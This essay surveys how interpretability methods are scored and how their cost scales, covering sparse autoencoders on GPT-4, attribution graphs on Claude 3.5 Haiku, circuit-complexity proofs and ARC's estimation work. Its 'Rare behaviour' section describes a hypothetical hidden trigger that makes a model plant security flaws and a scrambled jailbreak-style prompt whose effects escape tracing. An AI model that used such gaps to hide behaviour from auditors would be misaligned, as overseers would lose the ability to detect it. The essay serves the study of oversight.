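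This measure is imperfect too, because the compute depends on which models the researcher uses for comparison. A checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through a long training run is usually worse than a model designed for that smaller compute budget. Using checkpoints therefore overstates the compute needed to reach a given loss, which gives the substitute a higher score.

### What the last 0.4 may contain

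Loss is an average over all tokens, and predicting most tokens requires only what a model learns early, such as spelling, grammar and common phrases, so rare knowledge hardly affects the average. If a fact matters for one token in 10,000, and knowing it lowers the loss on that token by 5, it lowers the average by 0.0005. 800 such facts would account for the gap between 2.4 and 2.0, so a substitute could lose them all and still recover 95% of the loss.

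The gap could also come from a slightly inaccurate reconstruction that makes every prediction a little less confident, raising the loss by 0.4 everywhere without losing any facts. "Ten per cent of the compute" means only that the substitute predicts text as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The two models may fail on different tokens. To tell which explanation is nearer the truth, a judge can check how the extra loss is spread across tokens. If half of it falls on 1% of the tokens, the substitute has probably lost something specific, and somebody should read those tokens.

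### Sixteen million entries for one layer of GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens, using GPT-4's residual stream at one layer, five sixths of the way through the model. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* makes the same comparison.

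This result does not show that anyone understands a tenth of GPT-4. The experiment still uses all of GPT-4's original weights, and the dictionary intervenes in only one place. Similar dictionaries at every layer would each add errors, and the later ones would receive inputs that the earlier ones had already distorted. The score also fully counts entries that no one has looked at, because the autoencoder computes their strengths whether or not anyone has described them.

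Describing dictionary entries in words loses further information. Gao and colleagues discuss an entry that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A common automated procedure gives the description "fires on *stop*" a high score because it covers every case where the entry fires, even though it also covers many where the entry doesn't fire. They warn that this kind of error becomes more severe as dictionaries grow and entries become more specific. A stricter measure of coverage would predict each entry's strength from its written description and put those values into the model, so that the score included only what the descriptions capture.

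Sharkey and colleagues cite a smaller case in which the choice of training data made a large difference. Makelov and colleagues found that dictionaries reduced the performance of GPT-2 small by 10% when trained on text for one particular task, and by 40% when trained on the full range of text. A low error is easier to get on a narrow task, but it covers less of what the model does.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

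Enlarging dictionaries that are too small reduces the error. To judge them against Olah's fifth requirement, we need to know whether the error would eventually vanish as they grow.

Reconstruction error falls slowly as a dictionary gets larger. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained dictionaries on text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise whole passages. The error was proportional to the number of dictionary entries raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18, so halving it takes roughly 50 to 320 times as many entries.

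For GPT-4 there also seems to be a floor. Gao and colleagues found that their measurements fitted much better when they added a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. In their formula, n is the number of entries, k is the number active at once, and the logarithms are natural:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

Only the first term depends on the number of entries (n). With 16 million entries and 128 active at once (k), the first term is about 0.055 and the second about 0.177. The predicted error is therefore about 23% of the variance, and about three quarters of it would remain however many entries were added. Increasing k lowers this remaining error only slightly, and the formula holds only while k is small. The formula was also fitted to the dictionaries trained for the paper, so its predictions for infinitely large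 ones should not be given much weight.

Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor. They suggest that the activations contain either other kinds of structure that a sparse dictionary can't express or unstructured noise. The difference matters when judging the method, because noise would be harmless to leave out, while unexpressed structure might be an algorithm. Engels and colleagues found that much of the error is predictable from the activations, which is evidence against pure noise but doesn't show what the structure does.

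OpenAI thought that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. This estimate assumes that a large enough dictionary would capture them all. If the error floor is real and some error remains however large the dictionary gets, a method that relies only on larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce a full map.

### From one layer to a whole computation

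A dictionary for one layer lists what the model represents there, but does not show how the model computed those representations or how it uses them afterwards. Anthropic tried to cover the whole computation from prompt to answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024.

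The basis is a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers and leaves attention alone. At each layer ℓ, an encoder E reads the residual stream x and computes the strengths a of that layer's features. A JumpReLU then sets every strength below a threshold to zero:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

The features of a layer can write to its own MLP output and to those of all later layers. The imitation of layer 3's output, for instance, adds up contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3:

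ŷ(3) = D(1→3) a(1) + D(2→3) a(2) + D(3→3) a(3)

Each D is a table of weights from one layer's features to one layer's output. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output at every layer, together with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest version had 30 million features for Haiku and 10 million for a smaller research model with 18 layers.

Researchers can build a replacement model in which the transcoder supplies every MLP output. This is a severe test because errors in early layers disturb the inputs to later ones. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding the confident cases makes the test harder than ordinary text would be. Because the original's mistakes were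 also excluded, the figure doesn't measure whether the replacement would reproduce them, which an auditor would want to know.

Haiku is harder to reconstruct than the 18-layer model. Its transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5%, even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active on each token (235 on average, against 88).

### How an attribution graph works

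A substitute model that gives the wrong answer half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining an answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study and correct it in two ways.

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it. They add these differences back as constants, called error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep activations at a steady size, at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. This agreement is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes would produce the same match even if the transcoder had no features.

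With the attention frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts, so the researchers can draw the computation as a graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

In one example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose that a "say Austin" feature receives an input of 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital, and 1 from an error node (the numbers are invented). Its total input is 6, of which 5 comes from labeled features. The remaining 1 can't be traced further back, because the error node has no inputs of its own.

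A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program removes the nodes and links that contribute least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then read and name the surviving features and group similar ones by hand. For the Dallas prompt, this produced a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues checked the chain in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

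### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from labelled parts instead of error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. It is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If every node on a three-step path gets 80% of its input from labelled parts, completeness is 0.80, but only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt.

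For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 after the default pruning. These figures are for a single graph. The researchers used another prompt, about an acronym, to show what is lost by pruning.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
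| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes much more easily than 236, so the version people understand has the lowest coverage. The simplified diagrams in the published examples leave out even more, and the team chose not to score them.

A graph can get a higher replacement score because it is wrong. Ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, scored 0.37 on the telephone prompt with a completeness of 0.78, nearly the same as the cross-layer version's. On a different example prompt, their average path was 3.7 steps long, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version. Multiplying the completeness by itself once for each step predicts replacement scores of about 0.40 and 0.60, close to the measured scores. The match is rough and mixes two prompts, but it suggests that much of the cross-layer version's higher score comes from having fewer steps where something can be lost.

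Fewer steps are an advantage if the removed steps were repetitions. Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph in which seven successive features all stood for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version merged them into the earliest layer. But they note that merging can also hide real steps, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that the usual sparsity penalties can push training towards skipping such steps. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. A judge should therefore not accept a higher replacement score without separately testing the intermediate steps.

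### A quarter of the prompts

The remaining measure is the fraction of prompts tried for which the method gives a satisfactory account. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. This estimate is subjective because the researchers chose the prompts and decided what satisfied them, and they said the fraction was difficult to quantify precisely. They also said that even the successes captured only a small part of the mechanisms involved, and that the published cases were a biased sample, shaped by what their tools could detect.

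So "a quarter" means that the researchers learned something worth knowing for a quarter of the questions they asked, not that they understood 25% of Haiku.

One common reason these graphs fail is that they treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that fires on text after "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in attention. This gap need not show up as an error node, so a graph can score well on completeness and still omit the step researchers most wanted to explain.

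Researchers have since worked on this gap. Draye and colleagues' sparser attention leaves fewer links to explain. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, added interpretable attention to transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. These graphs have a new node type for attention, so they can in principle include the step missing from the multiple-choice graph. To show that coverage has improved, the researchers would need to repeat the two measurements from 2025: how often the full substitute matches the model without error nodes, and how often the graphs are satisfactory on prompts that somebody else picked.

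In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the weights themselves, including those in attention. On a model with 67 million parameters, they report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders achieve.

Explanations of single prompts are also hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An explanation of why Haiku completes one prompt with "during" may therefore not apply to another.

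*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found something similar for the sentences about Mary and John, using a different tracing method. For each of three language models, it traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, and no single circuit covered the task. The circuits fell into a small number of groups that depended on how the prompt was built. This is encouraging for coverage, because a researcher might need to explain only one circuit from each group. But because circuits differ between prompts, the average circuit for a task, which earlier studies usually reported, may not describe what the model does on any particular sentence.

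### Rare behaviour

Every measure with a formula here is an average or a total, and the problems that worried Olah in 2021 may be too rare to affect either noticeably. Suppose a model writes a security flaw into a program whenever the request names a certain company, and this affects one token in a million. If a substitute misses the behaviour completely, its loss on that token might be 10 higher, which would raise its average loss by 0.00001. On the invented curve above, compute recovered, the strictest of the averages, would fall by about 0.006 percentage points, too little to reveal that anything was missing.

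An autoencoder or transcoder is likely to omit rare events because it has a limited number of entries and is trained to reduce its average error. Reserving an entry for something that hardly ever happens would barely reduce that error. Something that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 40 times in the training text for the GPT-4 dictionary and about 16 times in the text for the Haiku transcoder. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, so a behaviour that depends on text several pages earlier could not have appeared in their training data or affected their scores.

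In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request to write a malicious office macro, worded with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words in the graph were error nodes, so the researchers could see the refusal features but could not trace what had activated them. This did not surprise them, since the prompt was unlike ordinary text. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards write prompts like this, and an auditor would most want the explanation to hold for those prompts.

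The error nodes were at least visible. Ameisen and colleagues use their scores partly to flag prompts on which the method does badly, and an auditor could do the same while a model is in use, sending the prompts with the highest error for human review. Many of these would be false alarms, because typing errors and odd formats are also unlike ordinary text. The auditor would also miss cases where the features reconstruct the activations well but are mislabelled. The researchers found that they had mislabelled several features even for addition, where they could check each feature against every possible sum of two-digit numbers. For example, they had taken a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be one for "the sum ends in 5".

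Other omissions leave no error. The graphs show only active features, but sometimes the important event is that a feature stayed off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents facts about a person it doesn't know, something may have wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features, which would then be missing from the graph. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

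Someone judging a method can ask for measurements that show failures an average would hide. The easiest is coverage on a chosen set, such as a few thousand requests that the model should refuse, which compares the loss before and after substitution on that set alone. When researchers don't know what to look for, they can run the substitute and the original on as much varied text as is practical, rank the tokens by how much the two outputs differ, and read the thousand with the largest differences. This can reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought of, if it occurs in the text. A loss of 2.4 instead of 2.0 is not very alarming if those thousand tokens are mostly misspellings and serial numbers, but even a score of 95% is bad if refusals keep appearing among them.

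## Estimating how cost grows with model size

Coverage measures what a method has explained so far, but whether the method could ever explain the rest depends on its cost. Olah's sixth requirement, in the text that Bergal and Beckstead published, is that cost should not grow exponentially with the size of the model or the complexity of the computation being studied.

A method has three kinds of cost. Machine time is the computation needed to run experiments and train dictionaries. Labour is the time that people or AI systems spend proposing, naming and checking explanations. Length is the size of the finished explanation, which somebody has to store, search and at least partly read. A method can require little of one and an impractical amount of another. For example, a large dictionary takes no human effort while it trains, but it is far too long for anyone to read.

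To estimate how cost grows, a judge can compare the cost of applying the same method to models of several sizes. Coverage should be the same for each model, because a method can appear to cost less on a large model simply by explaining less of it. If a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to explain, growth is linear. If it costs 100 times as much, cost rises with the square of size. The judge should then repeat the comparison on a single model with behaviours of different complexity, for example a rule with two steps and a rule with ten.

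### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a model has 10,000 parts, and a computer can run 1,000 ablation experiments a second.

| What the researcher removes | Number of experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| Every pair | 49,995,000 | 14 hours |
| Every group of three | about 167 billion | 5 years |
| Every possible subset | 2^10,000, or about 2 × 10^3,010 | out of reach of any computer |

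Only the last row grows exponentially, doubling with each added part, but the other rows can also grow too fast to be practical. A model with ten times as many parts also takes roughly ten times as long to run, so single ablations would take 100 times as long in total and pairs 1,000 times as long. Groups of three would take 10,000 times as long, increasing the five years to more than 50,000.

Removing parts one at a time, as in the first row, gives the wrong answer when one part can compensate for the loss of another. Researchers therefore need a way to find the combinations that matter without testing them all.

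### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces thousands of experiments with one calculation. Training already relies on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every activation. If a part's activation is a, its replacement is a′, and s is the score the researcher cares about, the method estimates

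change in s ≈ (a′ − a) × (gradient of s with respect to a)

This takes two ordinary runs, to get a and a′, and one backward pass, however many parts there are. For 10,000 parts, it saves thousands of runs.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between a and a′, but networks are nonlinear. Suppose s = ReLU(a − 5), with a = 4 and a′ = 8. At a = 4 the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero, so the method predicts no change, but the real change is 3. A researcher can reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between a and a′. At 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 the gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. Multiplying that by the change in a, which is 4, gives the correct 3. Using four points takes four times as many backward passes, which is still little compute.

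Averaging doesn't solve the problem of backups, which matter only once another part is gone. If the network uses the larger of two outputs, 3 and 2, the part that outputs 2 has a gradient of zero, and lowering its output doesn't change the score. Researchers can use the estimates to pick the 100 most promising parts and test all 4,950 pairs among them by actually ablating them, but a backup with a gradient of zero may not make the shortlist.

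### Removing parts one by one

Greedy pruning starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, putting a part back if its removal changes the behaviour more than slightly. The automatic tool by Conmy and colleagues works this way. With 10,000 parts, a single pass takes 10,000 experiments, while testing every subset of parts would take 2^10,000.

The result depends on the order in which the program removes parts. If one part can do a job alone, and fifty others can do it together, removing the one part first leaves a circuit of fifty. The method also can't remove two parts that cancel each other out, because removing either one alone changes the score. Small losses can add up too. If each removal may raise the error by 0.001, 5,000 removals could raise it by 5.

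Greedy pruning therefore finds a circuit that works but may not be the smallest. Any unnecessary parts make the explanation longer, and no one can tell from the output how many there are.

### Does reading the parameters avoid the explosion?

Olah (2022) gives a general reason for optimism in his case for reading a network's parameters. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality, but the parameters are a finite description of the network. Other researchers avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by studying a network only near one example.

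Realistic inputs are a small part of the space, but they still vary in a huge number of ways, since any object could enter a photograph from any side. He gives this as an objection to the reply that researchers need only understand realistic inputs, an approach he once favoured.

The argument shows that a description of manageable size exists, but not that anyone can answer questions about it in a manageable time. For example, a logical formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each of the form "x or not y or z", fits on a page or two, and a small ReLU network can compute it. But every known method for deciding whether any of the 2^100 possible inputs makes such a formula true takes an exponential amount of work in the worst case. An auditor who wants to know whether any input makes a model misbehave faces the same kind of problem.

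Olah also qualifies the argument in his note, pointing out that a parameter is meaningful only to someone who understands the activations it connects. Those activations also form a high-dimensional space, so researchers first have to split them into features that they can understand separately, much as a programmer splits a computer's memory into variables. Much of the work therefore shifts to finding the right features. The argument gives a reason why the effort of understanding a model might not explode as the model grows, but it doesn't rule that out.

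### Which questions are provably hard

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a question is hard for every possible method, including those not yet invented. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) does this for questions about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons. In the table, "intractable" means that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method can answer the question on every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

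| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output by itself? | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Can copying the activations of at most k neurons from another run bring that run's output with them? | Intractable | Intractable |
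| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | Intractable, but manageable if the set is small | Intractable in general |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another? | Tractable | Open |
| What is one working circuit, with one neuron whose removal breaks it? | Tractable | Open |

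The proofs encode a known hard puzzle as a network. In the earlier paper *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) used the puzzle of finding k people in a group who all know one another. They build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For three people, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would also solve the puzzle fast, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

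Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. For the smallest sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or one as close to the minimum in percentage terms as the user likes. Methods that are allowed to fail occasionally face similar barriers. These theorems don't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. The later paper shows that researchers can't confine the explosion in running time to a network's depth, its largest weight or the size of the circuit they want, so using shallow networks doesn't avoid the problem.

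Researchers can instead answer the tractable question in the last row. If they remove 10,000 neurons one by one, in any order, the behaviour works at the start and fails by the end, so the removal of some neuron must make it fail. A search that halves the range each time finds such a neuron in about 14 tests, but the circuit it returns may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that greedy tools such as Conmy's succeed mainly at questions like this one, which would explain why the circuits these tools find often contain extra parts and fail on new inputs.

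### Why the theorems do not settle the matter

The networks in these proofs encode puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. Checking whether a logical formula can be true is also intractable in the worst case, yet programs that do this work reasonably well on many practical formulas. Researchers could translate several of the one-input questions into such formulas and run these programs on them. This approach doesn't work for the all-inputs version of the sufficient-circuit question, which is in a harder class.

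Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because current tools often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is rather indirect, since a poor tool would return such circuits even if the network's true circuits were easy to find.

The theorems also concern a stricter goal than Olah's: finding the smallest circuit, or one below a set size, that reproduces the network's output exactly. A researcher may accept 60 neurons where 40 would do, or an output that is nearly the same. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs for future work. The theorems do exclude a general guarantee, so a vendor who claims that an automatic tool always finds the minimal circuit quickly in any network is almost certainly wrong. A judge should instead ask which structure in trained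 networks the method exploits, and whether anybody has measured how common that structure is.

### Proofs that shrink with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much work an explanation saves in one small case. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

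The most obvious way to prove this is to run the model on all 64^4 lists, nearly 17 million of them. For lists of ten numbers there would be more than 10^18. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the model works. The head attends far more to larger numbers than to smaller ones, and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so in the list (5, 3, 9, 8) the 9 gets about 77% of the attention.

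The "cubic" proof, which relies on reading the model's parameters, avoids the curse of dimensionality by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on simple lists built from the same numbers, such as (5, 5, 9, 8) and (3, 3, 9, 8), it must also be right on (5, 3, 9, 8). The simple lists contain at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the lists are. For lists of ten, that means at most a few million cases instead of 10^18.

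Even shorter proofs also use the finding that the attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They replace a large table of scores with a single direction and bound the error.

| Proof | Operations to check it | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
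| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the compute that brute force does, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next step saves much less compute and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. All the rows describe the same models, so the 34.9% guarantee is low because the proof could not rule out more errors, not because the models are bad. The trick handles sums more carefully but adds nothing to the explanation of the model, so a weak guarantee can come from clumsy algebra as well as from a poor explanation.

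A proof has to use the worst-case value, rather than the average, for any part of the model that the explanation leaves out. This makes it a much harder test than any in the section on correctness. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for models that the single-direction account described more accurately, so the tightness of the guarantee can serve as a rough grade for the explanation.

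### Small errors that add up

A worst-case proof can be too pessimistic when a network has many small errors without any pattern. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are independent, the total is usually around 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. A network whose right answer leads by 0.5 would almost never make a mistake, but the proof would fail because it must allow for the worst case. Depth makes this worse, because if each layer could double the error, the proof must allow for twenty layers multiplying it by about a million.

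Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer model, where the attention score comes from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying the product of these tables gave a small error. Simplifying each table first, then assuming the worst about how the errors combine, gave a limit orders of magnitude above the real error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect that such errors often just happen to cancel, for no reason that can be stated briefly.

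If that is right, a complete proof for a large model may have to be about as long as a brute-force proof, however well people understand the model's main algorithm. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and reasoning instead about how the errors will typically behave.

### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is pursuing that suggestion. The usual way to estimate how often a model does something is to run it on random inputs and count. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC aims for an algorithm that takes the model's parameters and an explanation of their structure, and makes an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computing.

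Sampling is hard to beat for estimating the probability of common events, but it is inefficient for rare ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An auditor would need about 10^18 samples to see one case. If she knows what the three conditions are and that they are independent, she can instead estimate each probability with around a million samples and multiply the results, using about three million samples in total.

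ARC requires that the explanation be no longer than the network's own parameters, up to a constant factor, and that using it take no more time than sampling. In the more practical version of the goal, an algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes no longer than training does, again up to a constant factor. If building the explanation took as long as training, the total computation would double.

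The approach saves labour, but its explanation is meant for a machine, and ARC expects that it may be as incomprehensible to people as the network is. So the approach would fail Olah's first requirement even if it succeeded completely. The approach also needs a formal definition of the event to estimate. ARC proposes to build a "catastrophe detector" out of other AI systems, but an auditor would still depend on the detector to recognise problems that nobody had thought of.

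### What ARC has achieved

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached the goal for networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs, a bell curve, and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. It tracks the neurons' averages, their covariances (how pairs vary together), and similar quantities for groups of three and four, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

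Each further level of detail multiplies the work. A layer of 256 neurons needs a table of 65,536 entries for pairs, about 17 million for groups of three and 4.3 billion for groups of four. Compressing these tables saves a factor of about 256 for groups of three or more. Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth and high accuracy targets, the compressed version beats sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

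ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests ReLU networks separately. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best algorithms beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. The advantage was larger for rare events. An algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times too rare for sampling to estimate at a similar budget. For example, the computing needed for a million samples was sometimes enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million event this accurately.

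The new method uses fewer operations than sampling but often takes longer to run, because nobody has tuned it for real hardware. Depth is a more serious limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error scales as (depth ÷ width)^K, where K is the highest level of detail. At a width of 256, each level would divide the error by about 64 in a 4-layer network but by only 1.3 in a 200-layer one, while still multiplying the work by 256.

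Above all, a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no algorithm to find. Training can make a few specific high-level terms important, and ARC says its method would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained. ARC's executive director calls the wider agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

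In 2026 ARC also opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, says one motive is that current methods fail on deeper networks. The first phase had closed by 18 August, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). An earlier version of that census cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. Good scores are of limited use here without an explanation of how they were achieved, so ARC set aside separate prizes for ideas.

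### The bill for a dictionary

Sparse dictionaries are the method that researchers have scaled furthest on large models, and the compute needed to train them grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4. If GPT-4's residual stream were 10,000 numbers wide (an assumption), each entry would have 20,000 weights, half for reading and half for writing, and the dictionary would have 320 billion. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 7.7 × 10^22 in total. An H100 processor at 40% of its top speed would need about 54,000 hours, so a thousand of them would need a little over two days. Code that skips inactive entries would need less compute, while running GPT-4 to produce the activations would need more.

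A large company can easily afford that for one layer. But OpenAI thought a full map might take billions or trillions of features. With the same assumptions and amount of text, a billion entries would take 3.4 million processor-hours. A trillion would take 3.4 billion, or nearly four years on 100,000 processors, and rare features would also require more text. Processor time grows only linearly with the number of entries, but the number of entries a model needs may grow quickly with model size, and nobody knows how quickly.

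In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features write to that layer and all later ones, so the number of tables of output weights grows faster than the number of layers. A model with 18 layers needs 171 tables, while one with 36 layers needs 666, nearly four times as many.

Someone must then work out what each dictionary entry means. At ten minutes per entry, a person would need about 1,300 working years to label 16 million entries. A language model can do the labelling instead. Assuming again, this time 3,000 tokens per entry and a price of one dollar per million tokens, labelling the whole dictionary would cost about $48,000, a billion entries would cost $3 million and a trillion would cost $3 billion. The model would process 48 billion tokens to label the 16 million entries, more than Gao and colleagues used to train the dictionary.

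These sums pay for short descriptions of single entries, some as loose as "fires on *stop*". Stricter tests cost more. The descriptions also leave out how entries affect one another, and 16 million entries form about 128 trillion pairs. Most pairs probably have no important connection, but finding those that do is the part of the work closest to Olah's first requirement.

Even if labelling is free, the total length of the descriptions becomes a problem. At 20 words each, they would fill about 3,200 books of 100,000 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than ten working years to finish them. An auditor could search them for a danger she had in mind, but to find one she hadn't thought of, she would need either a much shorter summary or a machine to read them for her.

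### What could bend the curve

Olah's main hope was that networks are simpler than they look because they contain motifs, which are patterns that recur across many circuits. The best example is the rotated copies among the curve detectors. Such symmetry simplified some early vision circuits by up to a factor of 50. He imagined that most neurons in language models might similarly belong to a few large families, including one for storing facts, and that a handful of variables could describe each member.

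How much a 50-fold cut in cost helps depends on how cost grows with model size. If cost grows linearly, researchers can explain a model 50 times as large for the same money. If it grows with the square of size, they can explain one about seven times as large. If each added part doubles the cost, they can add only five more parts. Using motifs changes how cost grows only if larger models contain more copies of the same patterns rather than more kinds of pattern.

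Modularity could save more work. Suppose the 10,000 parts fall into 1,000 modules of ten, and parts in different modules hardly interact. Each module has 1,024 subsets, so testing every subset of every module would take about a million experiments instead of 2^10,000. The number of experiments then grows exponentially with the size of a module but only linearly with the size of the model. Olah also imagined finding that social reasoning takes place in 0.1% of a model, so that an auditor looking for deception could ignore the rest.

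She could ignore it only with good evidence that nothing relevant happens there, and Sharkey and colleagues suggest in their review that the visible divisions of a transformer are poor guides to where its functions lie. Olah thought modularity was less fundamental than features. He compared this to software, where a program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables is far harder to understand.

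Work on one model may also carry over to the next. Olah's 2021 text proposes comparing two models the way programmers compare two versions of a file, so auditors only need to study what changed. This would help most with a series of similar models. But it requires a reliable way to match features between models, and dictionaries trained on the same layer with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their entries.

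AI labour lowers the price of every step that now needs a person, but it doesn't change how the number of steps grows with model size. If it cut the price of labour to a thousandth, researchers on the same budget could examine 1,000 times as many single parts, or all the pairs among about 32 times as many parts, but they could add only ten parts if they were testing every subset. An AI researcher might also discover a better method, which would be worth more than the cheaper labour.

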